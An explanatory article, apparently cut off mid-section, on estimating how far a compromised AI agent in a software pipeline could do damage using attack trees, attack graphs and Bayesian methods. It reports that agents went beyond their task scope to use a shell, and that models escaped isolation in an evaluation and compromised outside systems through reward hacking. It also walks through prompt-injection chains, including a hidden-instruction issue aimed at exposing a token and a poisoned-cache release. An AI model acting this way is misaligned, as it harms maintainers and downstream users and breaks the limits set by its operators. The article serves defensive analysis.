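# Estimating the blast radius of a compromised AI agent in software development pipelines

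## What an AI agent can touch in a development pipeline

The blast radius of a compromised component is the set of systems, credentials and users it can harm. In software development, that component may now be an AI agent. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent as a generative AI model together with software that gives it tools and lets it act at its own discretion. Development teams run such agents inside pipelines, the automated steps that test, build and publish software (also known as CI/CD, for continuous integration and delivery). A pipeline holds passwords to other systems and has the authority to send new versions of a program to everyone who uses it, so damage that starts there can spread widely. Engineers estimate how far it could spread by drawing attack trees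 and attack graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that lead from a first foothold to a target.

Most projects do not yet have an agent in their pipeline. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,938 active GitHub projects and found that 6,345 had declared one at some point. The share was 7.9% among projects less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones. The true share may be higher, because the search could miss agents that a project calls through a wrapper or a file stored elsewhere.

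### From issue to published package

Suppose a user finds a bug in an open-source library hosted on GitHub, the platform that nearly all the published research is about. A repository stores the library's files and their history. The user reports the bug by opening an issue, a thread that anyone with an account can start on a public project. A developer then writes a fix on a branch, a parallel line of the project's history, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the fix into the main line.

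Opening the pull request starts one or more workflows. A workflow is an automated job defined in a repository file, with its own trigger and permissions. It runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub provides a fresh virtual machine for each run, but a project can also use runners in its own data centre, which may be able to reach other internal systems.

The runner gets permission to work on the repository from an access token. GitHub creates a new token for each job, limits it to that one repository and lets it expire when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. To prevent endless loops, actions that a workflow takes with this token do not normally start other workflows. Explicit requests to start a workflow are an exception, which matters for agents because the second workflow may have more authority than the first.

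The access token grants access only to the repository. To reach a cloud account or an outside service, the workflow needs a secret, which is a password, key or token for that system.

Workflows can also affect one another through caches and build artifacts. A cache stores downloaded libraries and other files that are slow to produce, so that later runs can reuse them. A build artifact is a file that a job produces, such as the finished program, and that later jobs or people can use. The cache is the less obvious risk. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, runs share caches by branch or tag, regardless of which workflow wrote them, and restore the contents unchanged. A workflow with few permissions could therefore plant files that one with more permissions later executes. GitHub now gives workflows with low-trust triggers only read access to the main branch's caches.

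After a maintainer merges the fix, a release workflow builds the new version and uploads it to a package registry, the public store from which other people install the library. The main registry for JavaScript is npm. Uploading requires a publishing right, the authority to release new versions of the package. Projects used to keep a long-lasting npm token among their secrets for this purpose. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced an alternative, in which the package's owner names the workflow that may publish. The workflow proves its identity through a standard called OIDC, and npm exchanges that proof for a short-lived publishing token, as npm's *Trusted publishers* describes. The project no longer has to store a token because the workflow itself has the publishing right, but whoever controls what that workflow builds can still reach every downstream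 user, meaning every person or system that installs the package.

### Agents and scripts

For most of their history, pipelines ran only scripts, which carry out the same written steps each time. GitHub contrasts this fixed if-then automation with its agentic workflows, where the maintainer writes an instruction in ordinary language and an agent works out what to do. The agent runs where the script did and may inherit the same workspace, access token and outside credentials (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*).

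An agent differs from a script first in how untrusted text can affect it. Scripts have injection flaws too, but to exploit one, an attacker must insert text that the machine will accept as valid code. Wang and colleagues note that an attack on an agent doesn't need valid code. Ordinary sentences in an issue can be enough if the model treats them as instructions.

An agent also chooses its own steps. Someone who reads a short script carefully can list nearly everything it will do, but for an agent they can list only what its permissions allow. In an experiment in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent five tools and a task that required only reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, the agent went beyond the task's scope and turned to the command shell, a far more powerful tool. Ten runs with one model are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the result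 suggests that an estimate of blast radius should start from what the agent is able to do, because an estimate based on what its task requires will be too small.

An agent can also start work as soon as a stranger opens an issue and finish within minutes, before any maintainer has looked. Where a person must approve each step, the volume wears them down. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan call this approval fatigue, in which developers come to accept output they have not understood or verified. They base this on their judgement as practitioners, not on measurements, but it matters for any design that relies on human approval as a barrier.

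### Where agents sit

Of the 9,265 current agent workflows that Ogenrwot and colleagues examined, 38.4% appeared to review code, 34.4% to triage issues, and 5.7% to implement changes. These shares are rough because the researchers inferred the tasks from the workflow files.

Issue triage exposes agents to the public most directly. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) presents an agent that reads each new issue, searches the code and other issues, writes a comment and picks labels from a list of seven. The agent has read-only access to issues, and a separate mechanism posts the comment and applies the labels. Other triage agents have broader powers, such as a shell or a token that can write to the repository. Even an agent with no write access can cause changes if a later job acts on its answer. Wang and colleagues analyse a labelling workflow from OpenAI's Codex project in which one job asks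 the agent for labels and the next applies whatever the agent returns.

Code-review agents read the proposed change along with the title and description its author wrote. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents describes a reviewer that can only comment and suggest edits, which a developer can then apply with a couple of clicks. According to Nakibly and Babo (2026) in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, some review agents may also approve a pull request or request changes. If a project accepts the agent's approval in place of a person's, a compromised reviewer can let a harmful change through without writing any of it.

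Coding agents read issues, comments and repository files, and they need to run commands and save changes. What else they can touch varies widely. GitHub's own cloud agent takes requests only from people with write access and can push to only one branch, never directly to the main one. It receives only the secrets that the project has set aside for it, and a person must approve the workflows that its pull requests trigger before they run. An agent that a project installs in an ordinary workflow gets all of that workflow's access. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on pipeline agents, lists this access as a repository token, public comments, a shell on the runner and, in some configurations, the ability to start further workflows. Goel calls this last ability privilege amplification. An agent in a locked-down container may be able to start a workflow that has production credentials and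 permission to deploy.

Updates to dependencies, the third-party packages that a project relies on, bring in a different set of outsiders. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) describes an agent that reads a security advisory and the project's use of the affected package, opens a draft pull request and tries to repair any tests that the update breaks. GitLab's equivalent (2026) also reads the pipeline's error messages and the dependency's changelog, then commits its fixes to the same proposal. Strangers to the project usually write both the changelog and the new code that the tests will run.

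Some agents run on the developer's own machine instead of in the shared pipeline. They can read and edit local files, execute commands, install packages and call outside services. By default, GitHub's command-line agent stays within the folder where the developer started it and asks before modifying files or running risky commands. Users can turn these prompts off, and typically do in autonomous mode. Gumbley and Ryan worry about agents on developers' machines because developers tend to have elevated privileges. A compromised assistant can use the developer's access to move from the laptop to production systems, bypassing the permissions the project has set for its workflows.

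Maintainers seem to pay more attention to who can start an agent than to what it can do afterwards. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that, among workflows that an issue or comment can trigger, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% explicitly state the token's permissions. The rest rely on defaults set elsewhere, which may be strict or permissive, so you often can't determine an agent's reach from the workflow file alone.

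### How an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one whose actions no longer serve its operator. The best-known cause is prompt injection, text placed in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and data in one stream and, as Nakibly and Babo explain, cannot reliably tell them apart. On GitHub, pages do not display certain comments that remain in the raw text, so an agent may read instructions that the maintainer cannot see on the page. In July 2026, an issue that looked like an ordinary bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project contained hidden instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to expose the workflow's access token.

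Attackers can also compromise an agent through a poisoned tool or dependency. Microsoft's summary of the main risks to agents listed by OWASP, an industry group, includes tampered tools, plugins, registries and update channels. Gumbley and Ryan add the rules files that tell a coding assistant how to behave. A poisoned component can feed the model false instructions, so this risk overlaps with prompt injection. OWASP (2025) classifies an exploit involving GitHub's connector for agents as a supply-chain weakness, whereas Nakibly and Babo describe an attack through that connector as prompt injection, since it began with a malicious public issue. The distinction still matters because a poisoned package can also run its own code on the machine with the agent's permissions, even if the model resists every injection.

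Finally, an agent can do harm without any outsider's involvement if it pursues its assigned task through unauthorised means. NIST lists this separately, as the risk from "uncompromised models" that game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives. Nobody has tampered with the model in such cases, but the agent has still stopped serving its operator. The largest public case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal security evaluation got around their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) relays OpenAI's account of the causes, which included reward hacking (scoring well by means the task-setters did not intend) and persistence on tasks that looked impossible.

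These causes differ in likelihood and call for different defences, but a compromised agent has access to the same token, secrets and network connections whatever the cause.

### What blast radius means

Kainan and Hershman define the blast radius as the agent's surrounding software and every component the agent can influence inside it. GitHub uses the phrase in much the same way when it recommends read-only permissions to limit the blast radius "if an agent misbehaves". In this sense, the blast radius is a list of the assets a compromised agent could reach. This definition takes the compromise as given, so the list is no shorter when attacks are rare.

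Expected loss takes into account how likely an attack is. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, that the attacker then has a 10% chance of gaining permission to publish, and that the loss would be $500,000 if that happened. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 × $500,000, or $1,000 a year. What the agent can reach does not depend on how likely the attack is.

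The likelihood of an attack is hard to estimate. Nakibly and Babo examined about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 hidden attacks, roughly one per 3.3 million items. At that rate, a project that receives 33,000 items a year would receive one attack per century. But the average is a poor guide for any particular project. More than half of the attacks were aimed at a maintainer's own triage, review or pipeline agent, and one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, which shows that the attacker had studied the target. The count also excludes instructions written in plain view, because the search covered only hidden text.

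Realised harm is the damage an incident actually caused, such as stolen credentials or bad releases that users installed. In the Cline release incident, an issue aimed at a triage agent led through a poisoned cache to an unauthorised package release. Incident reports give the firmest evidence of the three because they describe routes that worked, but they are a poor measure of reach. An attacker may stop early or overlook a credential, so an incident that harmed almost nobody may have come within one step of reaching every downstream user.

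## How attack trees and attack graphs work

An estimate of blast radius has to cover routes that no attacker has taken yet, and a pipeline with many workflows, tokens and caches has too many to keep in mind. Attack trees and attack graphs are methods for finding and recording these routes. Both date from the late 1990s, and their standard examples are safes and office networks. They also apply to pipelines because they record only what each step requires and what the attacker gains from it.

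### Attack trees

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal at the root and branches into the ways of reaching it. The main example in Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) is opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner. This is an AND node because it works only if the thief is listening and the owner says the combination aloud. The analyst keeps splitting until the leaves, the steps at the ends of the branches, are concrete enough to judge.

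These judgements then determine the value of each node above them. If the analyst marks each leaf as possible or impossible, an OR node is possible when at least one of its branches is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If the analyst assigns costs instead, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, since the attacker can choose, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

Schneier uses the tree to test defences before anyone pays for them. In his illustrative figures, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the required bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would still cost only $60,000, because the thief could use threats instead. A defence on one branch of an OR node can raise the attacker's minimum cost only to that of the next-cheapest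 branch. Similarly, a project that removes its long-lived npm token but lets a poisoned cache into its release workflow leaves attackers another route.

### A tree of supply-chain attacks

In *SoK*, Ladisa, Plate and colleagues drew an attack tree for open-source software. Its root is the attacker's goal of getting malicious code into a package that downstream users then run. The researchers reviewed 183 scientific works, along with blog posts and incident reports, and identified 107 attack vectors. They linked these to 94 real incidents and 33 safeguards.

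The tree first divides by how far the attacker interferes with existing packages. An attacker can publish a new malicious package, imitate the name of a trusted one, or subvert a legitimate package. Subversion is by far the largest branch, and it splits into the stages a bug fix passes through to reach users: source code, build and distribution. Some subtrees, such as taking over a maintainer's account, appear under all three stages.

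This tree has only OR nodes. Ladisa and colleagues left out AND nodes because they wanted a taxonomy, in which every attack belongs to exactly one class. The tree works well as a checklist of ways in, but it doesn't record which steps an attacker has to combine. The Cline release incident required a compromised agent, a poisoned cache and a workflow that could publish, but the tree can't show that all three were necessary.

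The tree also assumes an attacker who starts with public information and no privileged access, and it excludes insiders. A compromised agent doesn't fit this model well, because the person who wrote the malicious issue may be an outsider, but the agent already holds a token and runs inside the project's own workflow. An analyst therefore has to start partway along a branch when using the tree for an agent.

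Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 17 experts and 134 software developers. The ratings are easy to overinterpret. Fourteen experts rated the attack tree's structure 4 or 5 out of 5, and 12 agreed that the tree was complete. Fifteen found it useful for understanding where open-source projects are vulnerable, but only five found it useful for understanding how attackers weigh costs and benefits. The experts also rated the usefulness and cost of each safeguard. Reviewing proposed changes had the highest average usefulness, 4.6, and scored 3.8 for cost. Protecting the production branch scored 4.2 for usefulness and only 2.0 for cost.

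The developers mainly reported which attacks they had heard of. Ninety per cent knew about malicious packages made from scratch, and 64% knew about code injected during the build, where a compromised pipeline agent may be working. None of these answers measures how likely an attack is or how much a safeguard reduces that likelihood, so an analyst can't use them as probabilities in the tree.

### From trees to graphs

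An attack tree describes the ways to reach one goal, whereas a blast radius estimate starts from a foothold and covers everything that could follow. A tree also becomes clumsy when one step serves several purposes, because the step has to be repeated, as the account-takeover subtrees are. An attack graph can include such a step once, with many routes passing through it.

Phillips and Swiler proposed an early version of the attack graph in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998). Each node is a stage of an attack, described by the machines the attacker has reached, the privileges gained there and any changes made so far. Each edge is an action by the attacker or an unwitting helper. The system builds the graph from a library of generic attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's abilities.

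In Phillips and Swiler's small example, the attacker has physical access to machine B and wants a user account on machine M. Working backwards from M, the generator finds that M accepts remote logins from B, and then that someone with physical access to B can take it over. This route combines two generic steps from the library. The generator can also work forwards from a break-in to explore what Phillips and Swiler call "the universe of possible consequences". An estimate of blast radius needs this forward search. However, their paper described a design, and they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

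Sheyner and colleagues later formalized the idea using model checking, in which software explores a system's possible states and looks for violations of a rule. Their model checker collected every violation instead of stopping at one, and together these violations formed the attack graph. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tested this tool on a network of ten machines with five vulnerabilities each. It ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

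### How MulVAL derives a route

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) takes a different approach that later work still builds on. The program it describes, also named MulVAL, stores separate facts, such as "this server accepts connections from the internet", and combines them with if-then rules that describe how attacks work in general.

One example network has a web server, a file server and a workstation. The analysis starts with four facts: the web server is open to the internet, both servers run software with a serious flaw, the web server is allowed to connect to the file server, and the workstation runs programs stored on the file server. One rule says that an attacker who can reach flawed software over the network can run code on that machine. Because the web server is both flawed and open to the internet, the rule adds a fifth fact, that the attacker controls it.

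Under another rule, an attacker who controls one machine can reach any other machine the network lets it connect to. The attacker can now reach the file server, and because its software is also flawed, the first rule applies again and the attacker gains control of it. The attacker can then alter the programs stored there. When an innocent user runs one of them, the attacker gains control of the workstation and access to the confidential project plan on it.

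MulVAL repeats this until the rules produce nothing new, then compares the access it derived with a policy that states who may use what. Nobody has to describe the route in advance, because MulVAL derives it from facts about single machines. An asset is reachable, meaning that a modelled route leads to it from the compromised component, if it appears among the derived facts. For a pipeline, the starting facts would include which token can write to the repository and which workflow restores which cache.

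Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on a real network with seven hundred users. The workstations had four known vulnerabilities, but only one opened a route from the internet. After the administrators fixed it, MulVAL reported no further violation, because an attacker could exploit the other three only from an account on the workstation, and only trusted people had accounts. The main practical benefit of a graph over a list of flaws is that it shows which flaws an attacker can reach. However, this result depended heavily on the assumption that account holders could be trusted. A compromised agent running on those workstations could have exploited the three remaining vulnerabilities.

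### Why graphs of conditions scale better

The two kinds of graph differ in size because their nodes stand for different things. In the graph from Sheyner's tool, a node is a snapshot of the entire network, with every condition marked true or false. Twenty conditions allow 2²⁰ snapshots, a little over a million, and each further condition doubles the number. An attack can't reach all of them, but it can reach too many for the program to handle. In a graph built from MulVAL's output, a node stands for one condition or one use of a rule, so the same twenty conditions need only twenty nodes, plus the nodes for the rules that connect them.

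This saving depends on monotonicity, an assumption that Ammann and colleagues had introduced to attack graphs. Under this assumption, an attacker never loses a capability by gaining another, so the order of the steps doesn't matter and the program needs to derive each condition only once. In their 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues proved that the resulting graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines, because the most demanding rule considers machines in pairs. They built graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory.

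Monotonicity does not quite hold in a pipeline, because an attacker loses a capability when a job's access token expires. A model that ignores this will sometimes include routes that take too long to work, and so overestimate the attacker's reach. For a safety estimate, overestimating is better than underestimating, but it hides some of the benefit of short-lived credentials.

The graph of conditions keeps the logic of Schneier's trees. A condition that the attacker can achieve in several ways is an OR node, and the use of a rule is an AND node, because the rule works only if all its requirements hold. Unlike in a tree, branches in the graph can share parts. In a version of the file-server example, the attacker can alter the stored programs through either flawed software or careless file-sharing settings, and both begin with control of the web server.

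A compact graph can still contain a huge number of routes. An earlier tool from the same project listed every route separately and ran into exponential growth on a real network of just 20 machines. Identifying which assets are reachable and which conditions many routes share is usually more practical than listing every route.

### Adding probabilities

The methods described so far show only whether a route exists. Schneier mentions that nodes could have probabilities but gives no formula for combining them. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray give the two usual rules for doing so in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*.

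For an AND node, where every step has to succeed, multiply the chances:

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the chances of the steps gives the chance that all of them succeed only if the steps are independent or each step's chance is estimated given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

For an OR node with independent routes, it is easier to begin with failure. The attacker fails only if every route fails, so the chance of success is one minus the product of the chances of failure:

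P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Independence matters a great deal for agents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2 chance of compromising a triage agent. From the agent, the attacker can gain permission to publish a package by two routes. The route through a cache has a 0.5 chance of success, and the route through a stolen token has a 0.3 chance.

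A tempting method is to calculate the chance of each full route and then combine them with the OR rule. The cache route has a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the token route 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The OR rule then gives 1 − (0.90 × 0.94) = 0.154.

This calculation is wrong because it treats the attacker as having two separate chances to compromise the agent, when both routes begin with the same compromise. The correct method first finds the probability that at least one onward route succeeds, 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65, and then multiplies that by the probability of the shared first step, which gives 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13.

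The error is only 0.024 here, but it grows with the number of routes. If ten onward routes were all certain to succeed, the wrong method would give a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The correct probability would still be 0.2, since every route requires the attacker to compromise the agent first. This mistake is especially likely in pipeline analysis because many routes can pass through one agent.

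The intermediate figure of 0.65 is also useful because it is the chance of reaching the publishing right once the agent is compromised. But it assumes that the cache route and the token route succeed or fail independently. If both depended on the same weakness, and the token route worked only when the cache route did, the token route would add nothing and the overall chance would fall to 0.10. Phillips and Swiler noticed a similar problem with user accounts. An attacker who can get into one account can often get into another, so they suggested treating access to several accounts as a single event.

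### Bayesian attack graphs

Shared steps are easy to spot when there are only two routes, but a graph with hundreds of conditions needs a program to track them. Bayesian attack graphs make this possible by giving each condition a table of probabilities. The table lists the attacker's chance of achieving that condition for every combination of the conditions directly before it being achieved or not. The program adds up all the combinations, weighted by how likely they are, so it counts each shared step only once.

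Poolsappasit and colleagues use a graph with four nodes to calculate the probability that a remote attacker gains full control of a file-transfer server. The attacker is active with probability 0.7. An active attacker can exploit one flaw with probability 0.85 and another with probability 0.70. Exploiting the first flaw gives full control with probability 0.65, and exploiting the second always does. The overall probability of full control is 0.606. Treating the two routes as independent would have given 0.687, which is too high because both routes depend on the same attacker being active.

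The tables also let an analyst revise the estimate when evidence arrives. If the administrator discovers that an attacker has taken over the server, the chance that the attacker exploited the second flaw rises from 0.49 to 0.81. Evidence of an earlier step also changes the estimates for later steps. In the invented agent example, a log entry proving that someone had compromised the agent would raise the chance of the attacker gaining the right to publish from 0.13 to 0.65.

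Defences fit into the same calculation by lowering some of the chances in a table. On a test network of eight machines, Poolsappasit and colleagues compared 13 possible defences, using made-up costs and losses. Filtering outside traffic and disabling a port scan raised the expected gain by 587 and 253 units when applied alone, but by only 729 together, because their protection partly overlapped. Another pair achieved more together than the sum of their separate effects. Ranking defences one at a time can therefore lead to a poor choice.

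Calculating these probabilities takes a lot of computing. The simple method that Poolsappasit and colleagues used considers every combination of true and false values, so adding probabilities brings back the exponential growth that graphs of conditions avoid. They suggest random sampling as one way to approximate the results. In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues propose more efficient algorithms that still give exact answers.

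### Known weaknesses and the published replies

A program can't derive a route that depends on a fact missing from its input. Nothing in the output shows that the route is missing, so the blast radius looks smaller than it is. For attack trees, Schneier recommends giving the draft to someone else to add attacks, and repeating this over several months if necessary. MulVAL uses a scanner on each machine to collect facts automatically, which helps but still leaves gaps. When Ou and colleagues tried their scanner on 47 machines around the world, they could log in to 39 and install it on 33, and 29 had reported back after 15 minutes. Facts can also be missing in pipelines. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that few of the agent workflows that an issue or comment can trigger specify their token's permissions.

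An attack graph tool can lack rules as well as facts. The 2005 version of MulVAL could reason about 84% of the catalogued vulnerabilities in Red Hat Linux. It had no rules for flaws that only leak information or only let an attacker alter data, because the public database didn't record precisely what an attacker could read or change. That gap may have been tolerable for an office network, but it would be serious in a pipeline, where a leaked secret can give an attacker access to the next system.

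Attack graphs can contain cycles, which the standard Bayesian calculation doesn't allow. An attacker who can run code as a machine's administrator can change its files, and someone who can change its files may be able to plant a program that gives administrator access. In a pipeline, write access to a repository can similarly lead to control of a workflow, whose token may grant that write access. MulVAL stores and reuses each result to avoid running forever, but the cycles can remain in the finished graph.

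Poolsappasit and colleagues remove cycles, reasoning that an attacker gains nothing by returning to a privilege already held. The argument is sound, but the choice of which edge to remove matters. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) give an example in which two conditions lead to each other and each can also be reached independently. Both edges of the loop are then part of real routes, so deleting either one loses a route. They propose testing each edge by removing the condition that depends on it and checking whether the program can still derive the other condition. If it can't, the edge is useless. They left the implementation of this test for later.

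The probabilities are often little better than guesses. Poolsappasit and colleagues use the administrator's own belief for the chance that an attacker appears at all. They calculate the chance of exploiting a known flaw from CVSS, a standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities. Their formula is 2 × AV × AC × AU, where the terms are the CVSS ratings for the access an attacker needs (AV), the complexity of the attack (AC) and the logins required (AU). These ratings describe how easy an attack is, and the formula includes no count of attempts or successes, so the result lacks the evidence that would normally support a probability. Updating on an incident doesn't fix this, because the update relies on the same probability tables.

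Phillips and Swiler proposed to obtain the numbers by polling experts, studying how often attacks occur and running experiments, including public test systems that security researchers could try to break into. They thought the numbers would almost surely be too inaccurate to justify looking only at the most likely route, so their method computes every route within a chosen margin of the best one. Steps that many of these routes share are probably weak points, even if the routes are ranked in the wrong order.

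The invented agent example shows why comparisons are more reliable than absolute figures. The chance of reaching the publishing right is 0.0325 if the chance of turning the agent is 0.05, and 0.26 if it is 0.4, so one uncertain guess changes the answer eightfold. But in either case, closing the cache route reduces the risk more than closing the token route does. An analyst can defend that ranking without knowing how often attackers turn agents, provided the onward chances are at least in the right order. Only a comparison with real attacks can show whether they are.

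Scanners cannot report vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered. Poolsappasit and colleagues allow for them by replacing the zeros in their tables with non-zero probabilities, so that an attacker may achieve a condition without any of the known requirements. In MulVAL's more concrete method, the analyst invents a flaw in one program, reruns the analysis to see whether it breaks the policy, and repeats this for every program. For a network of 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, testing the invented flaws one at a time took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. The method covers only programs in the model and kinds of flaw that the rules describe.

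Estimating an agent's blast radius involves the same kind of assumption. The analyst adds the agent's compromise as a fact, whether or not anyone knows how it would happen, and applies the rules to derive what follows. The original MulVAL had no rules about agents. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) set out to fill that gap in *ATAG*.

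## Attack graphs built for AI agents

ATAG adds facts and rules about agents to MulVAL's reasoning engine. It models applications in which several agents, each with its own task, pass work to one another. The original MulVAL couldn't represent one agent's answer becoming part of the next agent's instructions, and its scanners were built to detect software flaws rather than models that follow text they should ignore.

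### From agents to a graph

The analyst first describes the application as a set of facts. These record which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the final output, which tools each agent has, and any contact with outside services, such as websites and mail servers. Two agents are directly linked if one communicates with the other, for example by handing over its output, and indirectly linked if they exchange information through shared storage. For direct links, ATAG uses the same type of fact that MulVAL uses for permitted network connections, so a message between agents takes the place of a connection between machines.

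The analyst also needs a list of known weaknesses. Public databases provide one for ordinary software, but Gandhi and colleagues found no standard equivalent for language models and built their own. It has 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three research papers and the researchers' own attacks. Each record lists an attack, the exact model version, the kind of tool the model could use and whether that tool could read or write. It also includes the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants, if the source reports one. For example, an attack that poisons the reference documents of a small Llama 3 model has a success rate of 64%. A record for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, based on one of the researchers' own attacks, gives no rate.

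After the analyst states which model each agent runs on, ATAG looks up that model's records and converts them into facts. Other facts describe missing guardrails, such as an input filter on an agent.

Under one of the added rules, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives the user's input, runs on a model with a matching weakness and has no input filter. Under another, an attacker can make a second agent act beyond its intended role if that agent receives messages from the vulnerable one, its own model has a matching weakness and it has access to the internet. MulVAL applies these rules in the same way as those in the file-server example.

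ATAG's rules are much narrower than MulVAL's. MulVAL's original rule about flawed software applies to any network service, whereas ATAG's rules follow particular attack scenarios, such as fetching malicious mail or manipulating a model by putting it under stress. These rules can match the same scenario in a different application, but they can't be used to find a kind of attack that nobody has written down. To trace a route to a package registry, an analyst would have to add rules for workflows, tokens and releases.

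### How ATAG scores agents and routes

ATAG gives each agent a risk score:

agent's score = number of interactions × attack success rate

The number of interactions, counting both direct and indirect links with other agents, is a proxy for the damage a compromised agent could do. Multiplying this number by the success rate gives the agent's score. In an invented example, an agent with four links and a success rate of 0.5 scores 2.0, and one with two links and a rate of 0.8 scores 1.6.

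The number of links is only a rough stand-in for harm, as the email responder from the case studies shows. Its published description lists eight links among five agents. If each link counts for the agents at both ends, the orchestrator, which assigns work, and the agent that categorizes messages have four links each. The agents that set priorities and draft replies have three each, and the agent that fetches mail has two. All five run on the same model, so at equal success rates they would rank in that order. Yet the drafting agent sends mail to outsiders, and in the researchers' attack the private data left through it. Its connection to the mail server doesn't count as an interaction, so it isn't among the agent's three links.

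The mismatch could be worse in a pipeline. The formula doesn't account for agents' permissions, so a triage agent that exchanges messages with five others but can only add labels would score higher than a release agent that has one link but can publish.

ATAG scores a route by multiplying the scores of everything each rule requires. If several rules lead to the same condition, it takes the highest result. The score of the final goal is the score of the whole route.

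Taking the highest result means an extra route to the same condition raises the score only if it scores higher than all the others. This avoids counting a shared first step twice, the mistake in the earlier triage example, but it understates the risk when an attacker has several separate ways to succeed.

Multiplication can understate the risk much more when several steps depend on the same earlier one. In the rules for the email responder, the final data leak depends on the first prompt injection four times, once directly and three times through intermediate steps. Suppose the injection had a 0.5 chance of working and every other step were certain. The true chance of a leak would be 0.5, but multiplying at every rule would give 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. A Bayesian attack graph would count the injection only once. Gandhi and colleagues report no numerical scores for either case study, so it is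 unclear how much this distorts their rankings in practice.

### The trip planner and the email responder

Both case studies use GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The trip planner runs three agents in sequence. The first works out the destination from the user's request, the second researches it on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. The attacker inserts a reference to a malicious website into the request. The first agent passes it on, the second reads the site and accepts its false recommendations, and the third sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. ATAG's graph shows these three steps, each depending on the one before.

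In the email responder, the attacker starts with only the ability to send the user an email. A first message gets the categorising agent to include its own instructions in its output, and the drafting agent sends them back in a reply, which shows the attacker how the application handles mail. A second message gets the drafting agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with extracts. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent already has permission to search the mailbox and send mail.

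Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every weakness and route they had demonstrated. This is a weak test, because they wrote the rules with these scenarios in mind. It shows that an attack graph can express a chain of prompt injections, but not that ATAG would find a chain its authors had missed. They also don't report how often either attack worked.

Neither application is a development pipeline. They build no software, hold no deployment credentials and publish nothing, so the harm falls on a single user. But attacks can spread from agent to agent in a pipeline too. In both applications, an agent that never dealt with the attacker directly did the damage, using permissions it needed for its normal work.

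### What later designs put in the graph

Three designs from 2026 use different nodes and edges, largely because they apply at different times in a system's life.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) work from a system's plan, before there is a running system to scan. They use attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with defence nodes attached to the steps they hinder. The other nodes are the attacker's goals, the conditions an attacker must meet first and the attack steps. The edges are logical, as in Schneier's trees, but also include a sequential AND for steps that work only in a set order. For instance, an attacker must gain control of what reaches the model before injecting instructions into it.

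In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their graph after the agent has run. They call it Agent-BOM, after the bill of materials, an inventory of a product's parts. Some nodes represent parts of the agent, such as its model, prompts, tools and long-term memory. Other nodes record the run's outside inputs and the agent's goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. The edges show how the parts depend on each other, how one state of the run led to the next, which tool an action used and what one agent passed to another. An auditor starts at a suspicious node, traces back to its source and then traces forward to its effects.

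The forward trace resembles an estimate of blast radius, but it covers only the harm that occurred in the recorded run.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of a single agent before its release. The nodes in its graph are the agent's functions, classes and tools, and the edges show which of them call each other or pass data. The tool, also named AgentLens, marks nodes with possible weaknesses and notes the safeguards an attack would have to get past. It then searches for routes from any place where outside text enters to a dangerous operation, such as running a command or changing a file, and tests each route on the running agent.

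### What the tests found

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied their trees to a hypothetical healthcare assistant. They scored each step for ease of attack with a newer version of the CVSS formula, using the ratings of comparable flaws in real products. An OR node takes the score of its easiest branch, and an AND node takes the score of its hardest. These scores are not probabilities, so a route with ten easy steps scores the same as a route with one easy step.

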